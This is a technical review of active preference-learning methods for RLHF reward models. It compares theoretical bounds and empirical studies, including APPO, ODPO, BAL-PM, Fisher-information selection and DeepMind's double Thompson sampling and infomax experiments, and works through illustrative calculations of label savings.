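Developers may not control which prompts arrive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), prompts come at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner decides whether to request a label for each comparison. The paper's algorithm, active proximal policy optimization (APPO), draws one response at random. It then picks a second response that could plausibly beat the first by the most, based on the estimated reward gap plus a bonus for the uncertainty in that gap, called its width. If the width is below a threshold Γ, APPO uses the two responses without requesting a label and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the second response with one drawn from its current policy, requests a label and updates the policy.

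APPO's regret is of order d²/Δ and its query complexity is of order d²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. The threshold is small enough that, in a round without a query, the chosen response falls short of the best one by less than Δ. Any inferior response would fall short by at least Δ, so the chosen response must be the best.

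This argument works only if Δ is positive and the learner knows it in advance. If Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search. Language models can produce many answers of nearly equal quality, and the bound gets worse quickly as the difference in quality shrinks. With 100 features and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is a million, and halving Δ makes it four million. Ji and colleagues say that their analysis does not apply directly to ADPO, the DPO-based version they tested on a language model.

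AE-Borda and APPO are both optimistic: they favour responses whose reward might turn out to be high. The 2025 paper *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* finds that existing optimism-based methods for online training tend to collect comparisons that do little to reduce the most important uncertainties. It proves that the regret of such methods can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time.

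A poor choice of opponent can waste labels. Suppose responses A and B are about equally good and each beats a weak response C 99% of the time. Comparing A with B directly gives p(1 − p) = 0.25, but comparing either with C gives only 0.01. Estimating the gap between A and B through C therefore takes about a hundred times as many labels. The 2025 paper proposes directing queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a bandit model without shared features, the method's regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive constant that balances reward against distance from the starting model. With β = 1, regret grows as T^(2/3), so the average loss per round tends towards zero.

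### Choosing every comparison in advance

Scheid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to wait for a rater's answer before choosing each new query. Their method, ODPO, selects the whole dataset before anyone labels it. Since the probabilities p are then unknown, ODPO uses an information matrix without the p(1 − p) weights. It chooses the proportion in which to sample each available pair to minimize the largest width, a criterion called G-optimal design.

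Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same proportions also maximize the determinant, so G-optimal and D-optimal design coincide here. They also showed that the largest squared width is d for one label and d/T after T labels, which makes the largest width √(d/T). Error in the estimated weights contributes another factor of roughly √d, so the suboptimality gap is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

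Scheid and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any selection method, even one that waits for each answer, the gap is at least of order d/√T on some problem. Adaptive selection therefore cannot improve on the worst-case rate achieved by a well-designed fixed dataset. They suggest batches as a practical compromise.

The guarantee requires the prompts and responses to be available in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that no algorithm can ensure convergence if an adversary can supply different responses at each step. APPO avoids this problem by assuming that prompts come from a fixed distribution.

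### Favouring near-ties

The confidence-width rule can spend labels on a pair whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different goal, which is to identify the preferred response in every pair. If a confidence interval for the reward gap lies entirely above or below zero, the winner is known with high confidence and a more precise estimate adds nothing. Their greedy rule therefore queries the pair with the largest value of

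width − |estimated reward gap|.

Here width means half the length of the confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval contains zero. The table compares rules on three hypothetical pairs, using one standard error as the width.

| | Estimated gap | Width | Squared width × p(1 − p) | Width − gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair D | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.18 | −1.0 |
| Pair E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
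| Pair F | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.4 |

The confidence-width rule picks pair D, although its interval of 1 to 5 already makes the winner clear. The near-tie rule picks pair E. Uncertainty sampling, a common heuristic that queries the pair with the smallest estimated gap, picks pair F. Zhao and Jun describe D-optimal design as not depending on the interval's position. But the version they tested includes the p(1 − p) weights in its matrix, so it also gives less weight to one-sided pairs, and here it picks pair E as well.

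Zhao and Jun prove that the near-tie rule can need far fewer labels than the confidence-width rule. Suppose each of d pairs depends on a different feature, and all but one have a reward gap of 1, while the last has a small gap ε. The confidence-width rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The near-tie rule stops querying the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

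Their main theorem concerns a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and drops each pair once its winner is clear. Its leading term is

ρ* = min over sampling proportions of max over pairs of (zᵀ H⁻¹ z) / (z · θ*)²,

where H is the information matrix for those proportions. The denominator is the squared reward gap, so a problem is hard if some pair is both close and difficult to learn about from the others. Zhao and Jun call this the first instance-dependent guarantee for their setting, meaning that it adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem. APPO's bounds also vary between problems, but only through the number of features and the single smallest gap. They also prove a lower bound that matches ρ* up to a factor depending on the largest reward gap. That factor is about 3 if gaps reach 3, but about 2,750 if they reach 10.

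The elaborate algorithm is far from practical in the form the theorem covers. It needs a warm-up period, and its confidence bound is valid only for pairs chosen without looking at their labels, so it has to collect new labels for every selected pair at the end. Zhao and Jun tested a simplified version on 100 synthetic pairs with 15 features. They used 75 warm-up labels, whereas the theorem's formula requires more than six million at 95% confidence. With 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the simplified version settled more pairs than five alternatives, including random sampling and D-optimal design. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method because it concentrated on hard pairs that all involved nearly the same direction.

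Near-ties are important if every ranking counts equally. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should do more than find the best response, since it may still confuse the second and third. But confusing two responses with a reward gap of 0.01 lowers a policy's reward by only 0.01, and resolving such a pair can take thousands of labels. An exact tie, which their theory rules out, could use up the entire remaining label budget. The experimental evidence for choosing near-ties is also unsettled, since pairs with large quality gaps worked better in some language-model experiments.

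### How well the assumptions fit language models

All these algorithms except AE-Borda rely on fixed features in their main analysis. When developers train a whole reward model, the network that computes φ changes with every update. A feature difference recorded early in training may no longer describe the same pair, in which case the old entries in V give the wrong widths. Zhao and Jun avoid this in their tests on human comparisons by freezing the language model and training only a linear head, which keeps the experiment close to the theory but makes it less like ordinary practice. *ActiveDPO* (2026) criticizes earlier methods with guarantees for relying on restrictive assumptions such as linear rewards, though Das and colleagues extend their analysis to nonlinear classes of reward functions with limited complexity.

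A separate assumption is that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. When developers pool labels from raters with opposite preferences, the disagreement can look like a tie. The confidence-width rule eventually selects other pairs because the interval narrows with each label. The near-tie rule takes longer to do so because the interval still contains zero, so the pair still counts as unresolved.

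The bounds are also too loose to predict how many labels a project needs. Scheid and colleagues' theorem applies only with at least d² labels, which is 10,000 for 100 features and about 17 million for 4,096, a common size for the final layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. Under their assumptions, no policy can lose more than 2 on any prompt, but with 100 features their upper bound on the expected loss does not fall below 2 until about 33 million labels. Real performance could be far better with far fewer labels, but the theorem cannot show how much of that performance would come from the choice of comparisons.

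Worst-case results can also exaggerate the advantage over random sampling. In the length and formality example, ten in every eleven pairs in the pool might differ in length. Of 1,100 random labels, all on predicted ties, about 1,000 would then go to length and 100 to formality. The expected squared error in the reward gap would be 0.004 for length and 0.040 for formality. A G-optimal design would split the labels evenly and bring both errors to 0.0073. Random sampling would need 5.5 times as many labels to match that error on formality.

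Averaged over pairs as they occur in the pool, however, the expected squared error is 0.0073 under both methods. The G-optimal design reduces the error on the rare formality pairs but increases it on the common length pairs. A design that minimizes the average error would instead assign about three labels to length for every one to formality, and would save about 21% of the labels. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, random sampling would be close to the best design for either measure.

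## Tests on stored human labels

Random sampling works better on some pools of comparisons than on others. Researchers test random sampling on real comparisons without hiring raters by reusing datasets that people have already labelled.

### Replaying a labelled dataset

In a replay experiment, researchers train a reward model on a small labeled starting set and hide the remaining labels. An acquisition rule picks a batch of comparisons, the program reveals their human labels, and the researchers train the model again. They repeat these steps until the labeling budget runs out, then do the same with randomly drawn batches.

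Each method's learning curve plots accuracy on held-out comparisons against the number of labels. If random sampling reaches 60% accuracy after 3,000 labels and the selection rule reaches it after 2,000, the rule has saved a third of the labels. The saving varies along the curves and disappears once both runs have revealed the whole dataset, because they then have the same labels.

Testing several rules with live raters would mean paying people to label a new dataset for each rule. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, call this prohibitive for academic research. Even replaying stored labels takes a lot of computation. By their count, a modest study with five rules, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets trains 1,250 models. Researchers therefore seldom tune each model. A developer who runs the loop only once probably would, and tuning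 could change which rule performs best.

Tuning only the active method can also bias a comparison in its favor. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) tests its active method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a 70-million-parameter model. The main test against ordinary RLHF averages three runs and sets a tuning parameter, α, to the value that gave the active method its best accuracy. Picking the best of several settings can make a method look better by chance, especially with so few runs.

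Stored labels preserve the mistakes and disagreements of real raters, but they cover only the responses those raters saw. In *ActiveDPO*, the model writes new responses in each round, and the original dataset has no human labels for them. A test that uses only stored labels has to keep the old responses, so it can't show whether a selection rule would find better questions among new responses.

For this reason, Gleave and Irving warn in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that replay may underestimate active learning. Margatina and Aletras likewise argue that results on labelled datasets might be a lower bound on the benefit in practice. But they point out that replay treats every label as equally quick to obtain, while examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If each selected comparison took raters 50% longer, 2,000 of them would take as much time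 as 3,000 random ones, so using a third fewer comparisons would save no rater time.

### A negative result on summaries

Gleave and Irving reused the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The pool held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Another 50,719 formed the main test set, and 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles tested whether the model could handle a different kind of text.

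Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer, and training updated the entire network. To make the members differ further, each comparison was randomly given a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so each member learned from about half the labels.

At every step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that the acquisition rule ranked highest. Gleave and Irving tested three rules against random sampling:

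- Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5.
- The variance rule chose the comparison on which the members' predictions differed most, as Christiano and colleagues had done for Atari games and simulated robots.
- The Thompson rule picked one member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

After 4,096 labels, none of the rules gave significantly higher accuracy than random sampling on either kind of text. Runs with 1,024 labels gave the same result. Uncertainty sampling plausibly failed because it favours noisy comparisons, and some comparisons in this dataset were much noisier than others. The Thompson rule is designed more to find good summaries than to find gaps in the model's knowledge, so it was not an obvious way to improve accuracy. The variance rule should have avoided both problems.

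To find out why active learning did not help, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. This gave them the correct probability for every comparison, so they could check whether ensemble members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

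Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members' predictions can differ. They suggest training several language models from scratch or finding methods that work despite this similarity.

The weak correlation may not be the whole explanation. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.36, choosing the comparison with the highest disagreement from each 16 would select errors about 0.66 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect estimate of error. The rule would therefore lose more than half of the possible advantage, but not all of it. The model also may not learn much from the label of a comparison with a large error.

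The experiment would also have had trouble detecting a modest benefit. The 417-million-parameter model in these tests, when trained on all 92,858 labels, agreed with human choices on about 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, with a margin of error of three percentage points. That is only about 12 points better than guessing, which would give 50%. A rule that saved a substantial share of the labels might raise accuracy by only a point or so with the same number of labels, and five runs could easily miss that. The result is therefore good evidence against a large improvement from this ensemble, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

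### Adding prompt diversity

In 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford tested a different rule, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), on the same Reddit and news comparisons. They argued that choosing comparisons by epistemic uncertainty alone selects redundant ones, such as a whole batch of posts about family disputes. Bıyık and Sadigh had the same problem with batches of robot queries and dealt with it by discarding near-duplicates.

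BAL-PM adds a measure of diversity to the score instead. For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, it maximizes

U(x, y₁, y₂) + γ · H(prompts already chosen, together with x).

U is the epistemic uncertainty about the preference, measured by information gain as in Bıyık and colleagues' robotics work. H is the entropy of the chosen prompts in the language model's feature space, where prompts with similar content lie close together. It measures how widely the prompts are spread, and the program estimates it from the distances between neighbouring prompts. The weight γ sets how much diversity counts.

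Suppose the program has to choose two of three comparisons, with information gains of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.40 bits. The first two involve nearly identical posts, and the third involves a different subject. If the program ranks them by uncertainty alone, it picks the first two. A simplified diversity rule could add to each gain 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the distance to the nearest prompt already chosen. After the first choice, if the near-duplicate is 0.1 away and the other prompt is 1 away, their scores are 0.26 and 0.40, so the program picks the third comparison instead of the second.

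The entropy term requires no preference labels, so the program can update it after every choice within a batch. It can update U only after raters have answered and the model has been retrained. According to the Oxford researchers, a more varied training set also improves the uncertainty estimates that guide later choices.

BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict preferences equally well on the Reddit comparisons, and about 68% fewer on the news comparisons. The Reddit test used more text of the kind used in training, while the news test measured how well a model trained on Reddit comparisons carries over to news, where a varied set of prompts might be expected to help more. BAL-PM also consistently outperformed other Bayesian rules that add randomness to their choices, but the 33% and 68% figures compare it only with random sampling.

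A diversity term could work less well on an uncurated pool because it favours prompts unlike the others, which may include spam, garbled text and questions that no rater can judge. Margatina and Aletras describe an earlier study of visual question answering in which eight active-learning methods failed to beat random sampling because they selected groups of outliers. The Reddit comparisons had already been through someone else's data collection, so a replay on them gives little evidence of how BAL-PM would handle raw user prompts.

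### Fisher information on embeddings

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), later published as *Active Reward Modeling*, took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets but did not use the stored human labels. The study used three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave each training prompt ten responses. Existing reward models, which the paper calls "golden", supplied the preferences between responses and also served as the standard for evaluation.

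Shen and colleagues converted each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict the reward from these embeddings. Retraining the network on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts and chose from 20,000 possible comparisons.

Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, including random sampling. Entropy sampling favours pairs with predicted preferences near 0.5, while a maximum-difference rule favours pairs with a large gap in predicted reward. Two rules select for variety in the embeddings without using the predicted preferences. BatchBALD scores whole batches by information gain. The remaining two rules are versions of D-optimal design, which scores comparisons by their Fisher information and so favours varied pairs whose outcomes are not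 almost certain. Both versions calculate this information from the network's last hidden layer, and one also accounts for the comparisons already labelled.

Finding the best batch exactly would require checking far too many combinations. The paper's shortcut starts with every candidate in the batch and estimates how much removing each one would lower the determinant of the information matrix. It ranks candidates by the same score as one-at-a-time D-optimal design, p(1 − p) zᵀ V⁻¹ z, with V calculated from the full candidate pool. If 100 identical pairs are the only ones with a certain feature, each scores 1/100, while the only pair with another feature scores 1. The shortcut therefore gives common pairs low scores. But it scores every pair before choosing any, so two copies of a rare pair can both rank highly. BAL-PM's entropy term can lower the second copy's score once the first is in the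 batch.

Both D-optimal rules outperformed the others, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues measured how closely the learned scores matched the golden model's ranking of 500 responses to each test prompt. They also measured the golden reward of the response that the learned model ranked first. The D-optimal rules did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which are practical when the network is small. The paper does not give a single percentage for these improvements that can be compared with BAL-PM's 33% and 68%.

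In another test, Shen and colleagues compared responses to different prompts. This improved every method, and entropy sampling most of all. A golden reward model can score any two responses, but a person might have no sensible way to judge whether a recipe is better than an apology letter. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons assume a reward scale that applies across prompts.

Active learning that works with artificial labels may not work with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active learning on simulated control tasks, mostly with labels computed from the true reward. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the active methods outperformed the random version, and all the models predicted the labels poorly. The methods were designed for a single rater, so disagreement within the crowd may have contributed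 to the failure. Robot control differs greatly from text, but the result is a reason not to treat Shen and colleagues' findings as evidence about human labels.

### What could explain the reversal

| | Gleave and Irving | BAL-PM | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | People | Reward models |
| Trained part of the reward model | The whole language model | Small networks on fixed features | A small network on fixed embeddings |
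| Basis for selection | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble disagreement and prompt entropy | Fisher information |
| Result compared with random sampling | No significant improvement | About 33% and 68% fewer labels | Better rankings and selected responses |

The first two columns offer the closest comparison because both experiments used the same human labels. Greater independence among ensemble members probably doesn't explain the difference. BAL-PM's members all use features from one frozen language model, so they have even more in common at the start of training than Gleave and Irving's did. BAL-PM's success therefore suggests that developers can benefit from active selection without training several language models from scratch. The disagreement among BAL-PM's small networks may still have been more useful than the disagreement among Gleave and Irving's fine-tuned models.

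Prompt diversity has more direct support, since BAL-PM beat Bayesian rules that also use epistemic uncertainty but lack its entropy term. But diversity does not fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because their program chose each comparison from a new random group of 16, which would already have kept it from repeatedly selecting near-duplicates from the whole pool.

Stronger features may also have contributed. BAL-PM used a larger language model than Gleave and Irving's, and a small network can learn from few labels if the features already separate good responses from bad ones. Shen and colleagues attribute their success partly to embeddings in which reward is close to linear, and warn that their method depends on the quality of those embeddings. Zhao and Jun, who also kept the language model fixed, report consistent improvements over existing methods on real preference datasets. But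 good features help random sampling too, and the rules in Shen and colleagues' experiment performed differently even though they all used the same embeddings, so the features cannot explain the whole advantage. Variety alone cannot explain it either, because the D-optimal rules beat those that considered only variety.

Prompt diversity is thus the best-supported explanation for why BAL-PM needs fewer labels, but how much its fixed features contribute remains uncertain. Running Gleave and Irving's variance rule on those features, with the same random groups of 16, would help to separate the two effects.

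### From held-out comparisons to a finished model

The tests in Gleave and Irving and in the BAL-PM paper measure how well a reward model predicts human choices between existing responses. Policy training favours the highest-scoring responses, so a few errors among these can matter more than many errors elsewhere.

Suppose a reward model ranks 500 responses correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 99.6% of the pairwise comparisons right, and its rank correlation with the true order is 0.988. But a developer who uses it to pick the best response will get the worst one. Shen and colleagues' test of the top-ranked response would catch this error, although they did not train a language model on the learned reward either.

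Held-out comparisons also come from the same collection as the training data, so they are a poor test for over-optimization. A reward model that has learned to favour confident wording could score well on the stored summaries, where confidence and accuracy often go together, and then give high rewards to confident mistakes in new summaries.

A dataset may also suit only the model that helped choose it. Margatina and Aletras cite earlier work in which data selected with one model disadvantaged models from a different family. This matters to developers who reuse their comparisons to train new reward models later, because a random sample is not tied to an old model's weaknesses.

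The benefit of active selection could shrink further if the updated language model already produces varied, relevant responses, because random sampling would then draw from a better pool. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested this by training language models with online DPO and found little or no benefit from active selection.

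## Tests with simulated raters at Google DeepMind

A language model generates new responses as it trains, and no stored dataset has labels for them. Two Google DeepMind studies, which share three authors, avoid this problem by using a large reward model as the rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the learned reward and left the language model unchanged, while Asghari and colleagues trained both. Each study reports that active selection, or a system that includes it, reached a given level of performance with about a tenth of the labels.

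### A reward model in place of people

The rater in each study is a reward model that Google built from a large Gemini model and trained on human comparisons. It scores both responses in a pair, converts the gap between the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and draws a label at random with that probability. Because it can label any pair immediately, researchers can give every acquisition rule tens of thousands of labels on the responses the learner produces.

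For the 2024 study, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a Gemini Pro rater on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It agreed with the human choice on 75.5% of held-out helpfulness comparisons and 74.8% of held-out harmlessness comparisons. Disagreement among people could explain why these figures aren't higher. If people split 75 to 25 on every comparison, even a rater that always picked the majority choice would match a single recorded label only 75% of the time.

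Both studies use a rater much larger than the learner, so that its choices are more complex than the learner can easily represent. The researchers reason that human choices may be too. The rater is otherwise simpler than a group of people. It gives each response a single score, so it can never systematically prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its noise also follows exactly the formula that the learner assumes, which gives the learner an advantage. Bıyık and colleagues' information-gain rule had the same advantage in their robot simulations.

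### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network computes r(x, y | z), where the extra input z is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Both studies use the simplest version, in which z is the index of an ensemble member.

The ten heads in the 2024 ensemble sit on top of Gemini Nano, a small language model whose weights stay frozen. Larger ensembles performed marginally better. As in *RewardUQ*, a penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues divide this penalty by the number of labels collected, so after 3,200 labels it is a hundredth as strong as after the first 32.

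Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 members, each the sum of two small networks. One, called a prior network, keeps its random initial weights, while the other learns from the labels. Suppose two members' prior networks give the same pair of responses reward gaps of +1 and −1. If the labels indicate which response is better, the trainable networks learn to compensate for this difference. Without relevant labels, the difference remains, and the members' disagreement indicates uncertainty. A separate head provides the single best estimate of reward, which is used to train the language model.

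Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their ensemble with a single reward model after training each on 40,000 labels. The two predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels together.

For example, suppose a single model predicts a 0.5 probability that a rater will prefer the first response in a pair, while an ensemble averages 0.5 but is split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Ten raters then label the pair, and all but the last choose the first response. The single model gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. The ensemble gives it about 1 in 52, because half its members predict 0.9. Joint prediction therefore tests whether an ensemble distinguishes missing knowledge from rater noise, but it does not directly test whether the members disagree most where the model is most wrong. Gleave and Irving had found only a weak relation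 between disagreement and error in their ensembles.

### Four ways to choose a pair

In each round of the 2024 study, the learner received 32 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and submitted one pair of responses to each. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the pair:

- Passive exploration, the random-sampling baseline, takes two different responses directly from Gemini Nano.
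- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model. It samples two of 100 candidate responses with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is called the temperature. A low temperature strongly favours high-scoring responses, and a very high one makes the rule equivalent to passive exploration.
- Infomax calculates every ensemble member's prediction for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 candidates. It selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
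- Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and takes the candidate that it scores highest. It then draws again to choose the second response. If 30 draws all lead back to the first response, the rule picks the second at random.

Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, where it compares responses that already seem good. The researchers tried many other rules that use only a single reward estimate and found none better. Boltzmann exploration therefore serves as a control for double Thompson sampling, which also favours promising responses but accounts for uncertainty.

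Infomax and double Thompson sampling can choose very different pairs from the same ensemble. Suppose two members give four responses these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Second member | 1 | 2 | −5 | −1 |

The first member predicts that C will beat D 98% of the time, and the second predicts 2%, so the variance is 0.23. For A against B, the predictions are 73% and 27%, and the variance is 0.05. Every other pair has a variance below 0.01, since both members give A and B a high probability of beating C and D. Infomax therefore selects C and D, although both are poor. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because one member scores A highest and the other scores B highest.

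If these two members were the only possibilities, comparing C with D would be a good choice, because the label would strongly indicate which member was right and therefore whether A or B was better. Infomax wastes the label when the order of C and D is unrelated to the order of A and B. If there are four members, one for each possible combination of the two orders, Infomax still selects C and D, but the label gives no information about A and B. A learner that then chose between A and B at random would lose half a point of reward on average. A label on A and B would reduce that expected loss to 0.27.

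### The tenfold saving in 2024

Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward model to choose among responses, not to train a language model. For each of 2,048 held-out prompts, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The rater gave the probability that it would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

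Across five runs of each rule, double Thompson sampling achieved the best win rates. Infomax performed very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information about rewards whether or not that information helped to find good responses. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels, or about 3,000, to match the performance of passive exploration after 30,000.

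They also followed one pair of responses for which the rater preferred the first 57.5% of the time. Both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration sometimes predicted the wrong preference. After 40,000 labels, double Thompson sampling had corrected its prediction, but Boltzmann exploration had not. The example illustrates how tracking uncertainty can help a learner recover from a mistake, but the preference was weak, and one pair doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

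The tenfold figure may be inflated because each learner trained only on its most recent 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling could still use all of its 3,000 labels, while passive exploration had discarded almost nine-tenths of its 30,000, although these had influenced earlier updates to the reward model. A passive learner that kept all its labels might have performed better, but Dwaracherla and colleagues do not report a test in which learners kept more than 3,200.

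The reduction in labels also depends on the win rate at which the methods are compared. All the learning curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reward models. As the passive curve flattens, even a slightly higher win rate requires many more passive labels, so the ratio of passive to active labels rises. No number of passive labels would be enough to reach a win rate above that plateau. The researchers think the advantage of active learning grows with the volume of feedback and might reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but they acknowledge that their plots are not conclusive.

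### Training the language model as labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues used Gemma 9B, a model with nine billion parameters, as the learner and based the rater on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They drew 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection covering subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Each prompt was unique and received one label. They set aside another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation, in which the rater compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

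They tested offline, periodic and online training, and a fourth version that adds an ensemble to online training. For each batch of 64 prompts, the fourth version works as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The 100 ensemble members predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairs for each prompt, and infomax selects one pair.
3. The rater labels the 64 selected pairs.
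4. The program updates the main reward model, including the language-model layers beneath its head. It then updates the ensemble's trainable networks without changing those layers.
5. The program updates the language model with rewards from the main reward model.

The language-model update uses a reinforcement signal of p − 0.5, where p is the predicted chance that a response will beat its opponent. If a response has an 80% chance of winning, its signal is +0.3 and its opponent's is −0.3, so training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. A penalty also keeps the model close to a running average of its recent weights.

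According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms suffer from "tanking", in which performance improves for a while and then collapses. Lowering the learning rate delays the collapse, and researchers can also go back to a version of the model saved before it happened. Both remedies gave worse performance than their own, the affirmative nudge, which adds a small positive number ε to every signal:

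signal = p − 0.5 + ε.

For illustration, setting ε = 0.05 changes the signals from +0.3 and −0.3 to +0.35 and −0.25. The original signals sum to zero and the new ones to 2ε, so the update on balance favours text the model has already produced. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents tanking but do not explain why. One possible explanation is that making a poor response less likely shifts probability to other text, including text on which the reward model is unreliable, and a net push towards sampled responses would limit that shift.

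### Online updating and the choice of pairs

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the infomax version matched offline training on 200,000. That saving combines the effects of online training and active selection.

The paper plots all four versions but gives a number only for the comparison between the infomax and offline versions. Periodic and online training both improved on offline training, but neither matched the infomax version, as noted in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study. Both online updating and the choice of pairs therefore contributed to the savings in labels. These savings multiply, so if online updating alone reduced the labels needed by a factor of four, choosing pairs would account for a further factor of 2.5. The curves show how the methods rank, but the text does not give enough information to calculate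 the actual split.

The comparison between the online and infomax versions comes closest to isolating the value of choosing pairs rather than picking them at random. Both versions generate 16 responses to each prompt and collect labels at the same times, but the online version picks two of the 16 at random. The infomax version also has a more complex main reward head, but this is unlikely to explain its advantage because the researchers found that such a head did not help the other versions.

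Online and offline training differ in more than the timing of labels. Only the online version uses the affirmative nudge, includes the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses in its language-model updates, and performs updates on additional prompts that the rater never labels. Some of the apparent benefit of online collection may therefore come from a better way of training the language model. Offline training does have one advantage, since the researchers keep whichever saved version of its model performs best on the tuning prompts.

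The study also does not establish how much of infomax's advantage depends on estimating uncertainty. Even before training, infomax tends to select responses that differ noticeably. For a prompt about why the US government issued an executive order on gold in 1933, the pair with the least variance consisted of two nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the most variance, both responses gave the same main reason, but one supported it with a bulleted list of background facts and the other with a quotation from the article. A rule that simply selected dissimilar responses might capture part of the benefit without an ensemble. Asghari and colleagues did not test such a rule or include a version of Boltzmann exploration. The 2024 study therefore provides stronger evidence that uncertainty estimates add something beyond a single reward estimate.

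### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their system would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They did not measure this thousandfold saving. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended both curves:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b).

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve equals 0.5, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Each method has its own a and b, but the text does not give their fitted values.

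Setting the two curves equal shows how the projected saving grows. If n labels are enough for the infomax version, the number m that offline training needs for the same win rate is

m = a_off · (n/a_info)^(b_info/b_off).

Offline training reportedly needs roughly 200,000 labels to match 20,000 infomax labels, and a billion to match a million. These figures imply that b_info/b_off is about 2.2. Matching twice as many infomax labels would then take about 4.5 times as many offline labels, so the projected saving grows with the number of labels.

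The projected saving is sensitive to that ratio. If the saving at 20,000 labels stayed at tenfold, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 430-fold with a ratio 10% lower and about 2,300-fold with a ratio 10% higher. The projection also extends far beyond the data. A million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and a billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used for offline training.

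The formula assumes that both methods' win rates against the starting model would eventually reach 100%, but the learning curves in the 2024 study appeared to level off. If the infomax version reached a plateau, offline training might need far fewer than a billion labels to match it. If offline training reached a lower plateau, it would never match the infomax version, however many labels it used. The measured tenfold saving is therefore much better supported than the thousandfold projection.

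### Why the later system uses infomax

Double Thompson sampling had clearly beaten infomax in 2024, yet Asghari and colleagues chose infomax. They explain that it selects comparisons likely to be informative, but they do not compare it with double Thompson sampling or say why they switched. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the choice, but neither study tests these explanations.

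The most likely explanation is that the language model now improves during training. In 2024, all the candidates came from an unchanged Gemini Nano, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses that were no longer useful to the learner. In 2026, the candidates come from the current model, which produces fewer poor responses as it learns. More of the information infomax gathers should therefore be about responses worth comparing.

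The two systems also use the learned reward differently. The 2024 system only had to identify the best of 100 responses, so confusing the two worst did no harm. The 2026 system trains the language model on both good and bad responses, including the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so an error in scoring a poor response can affect the update.

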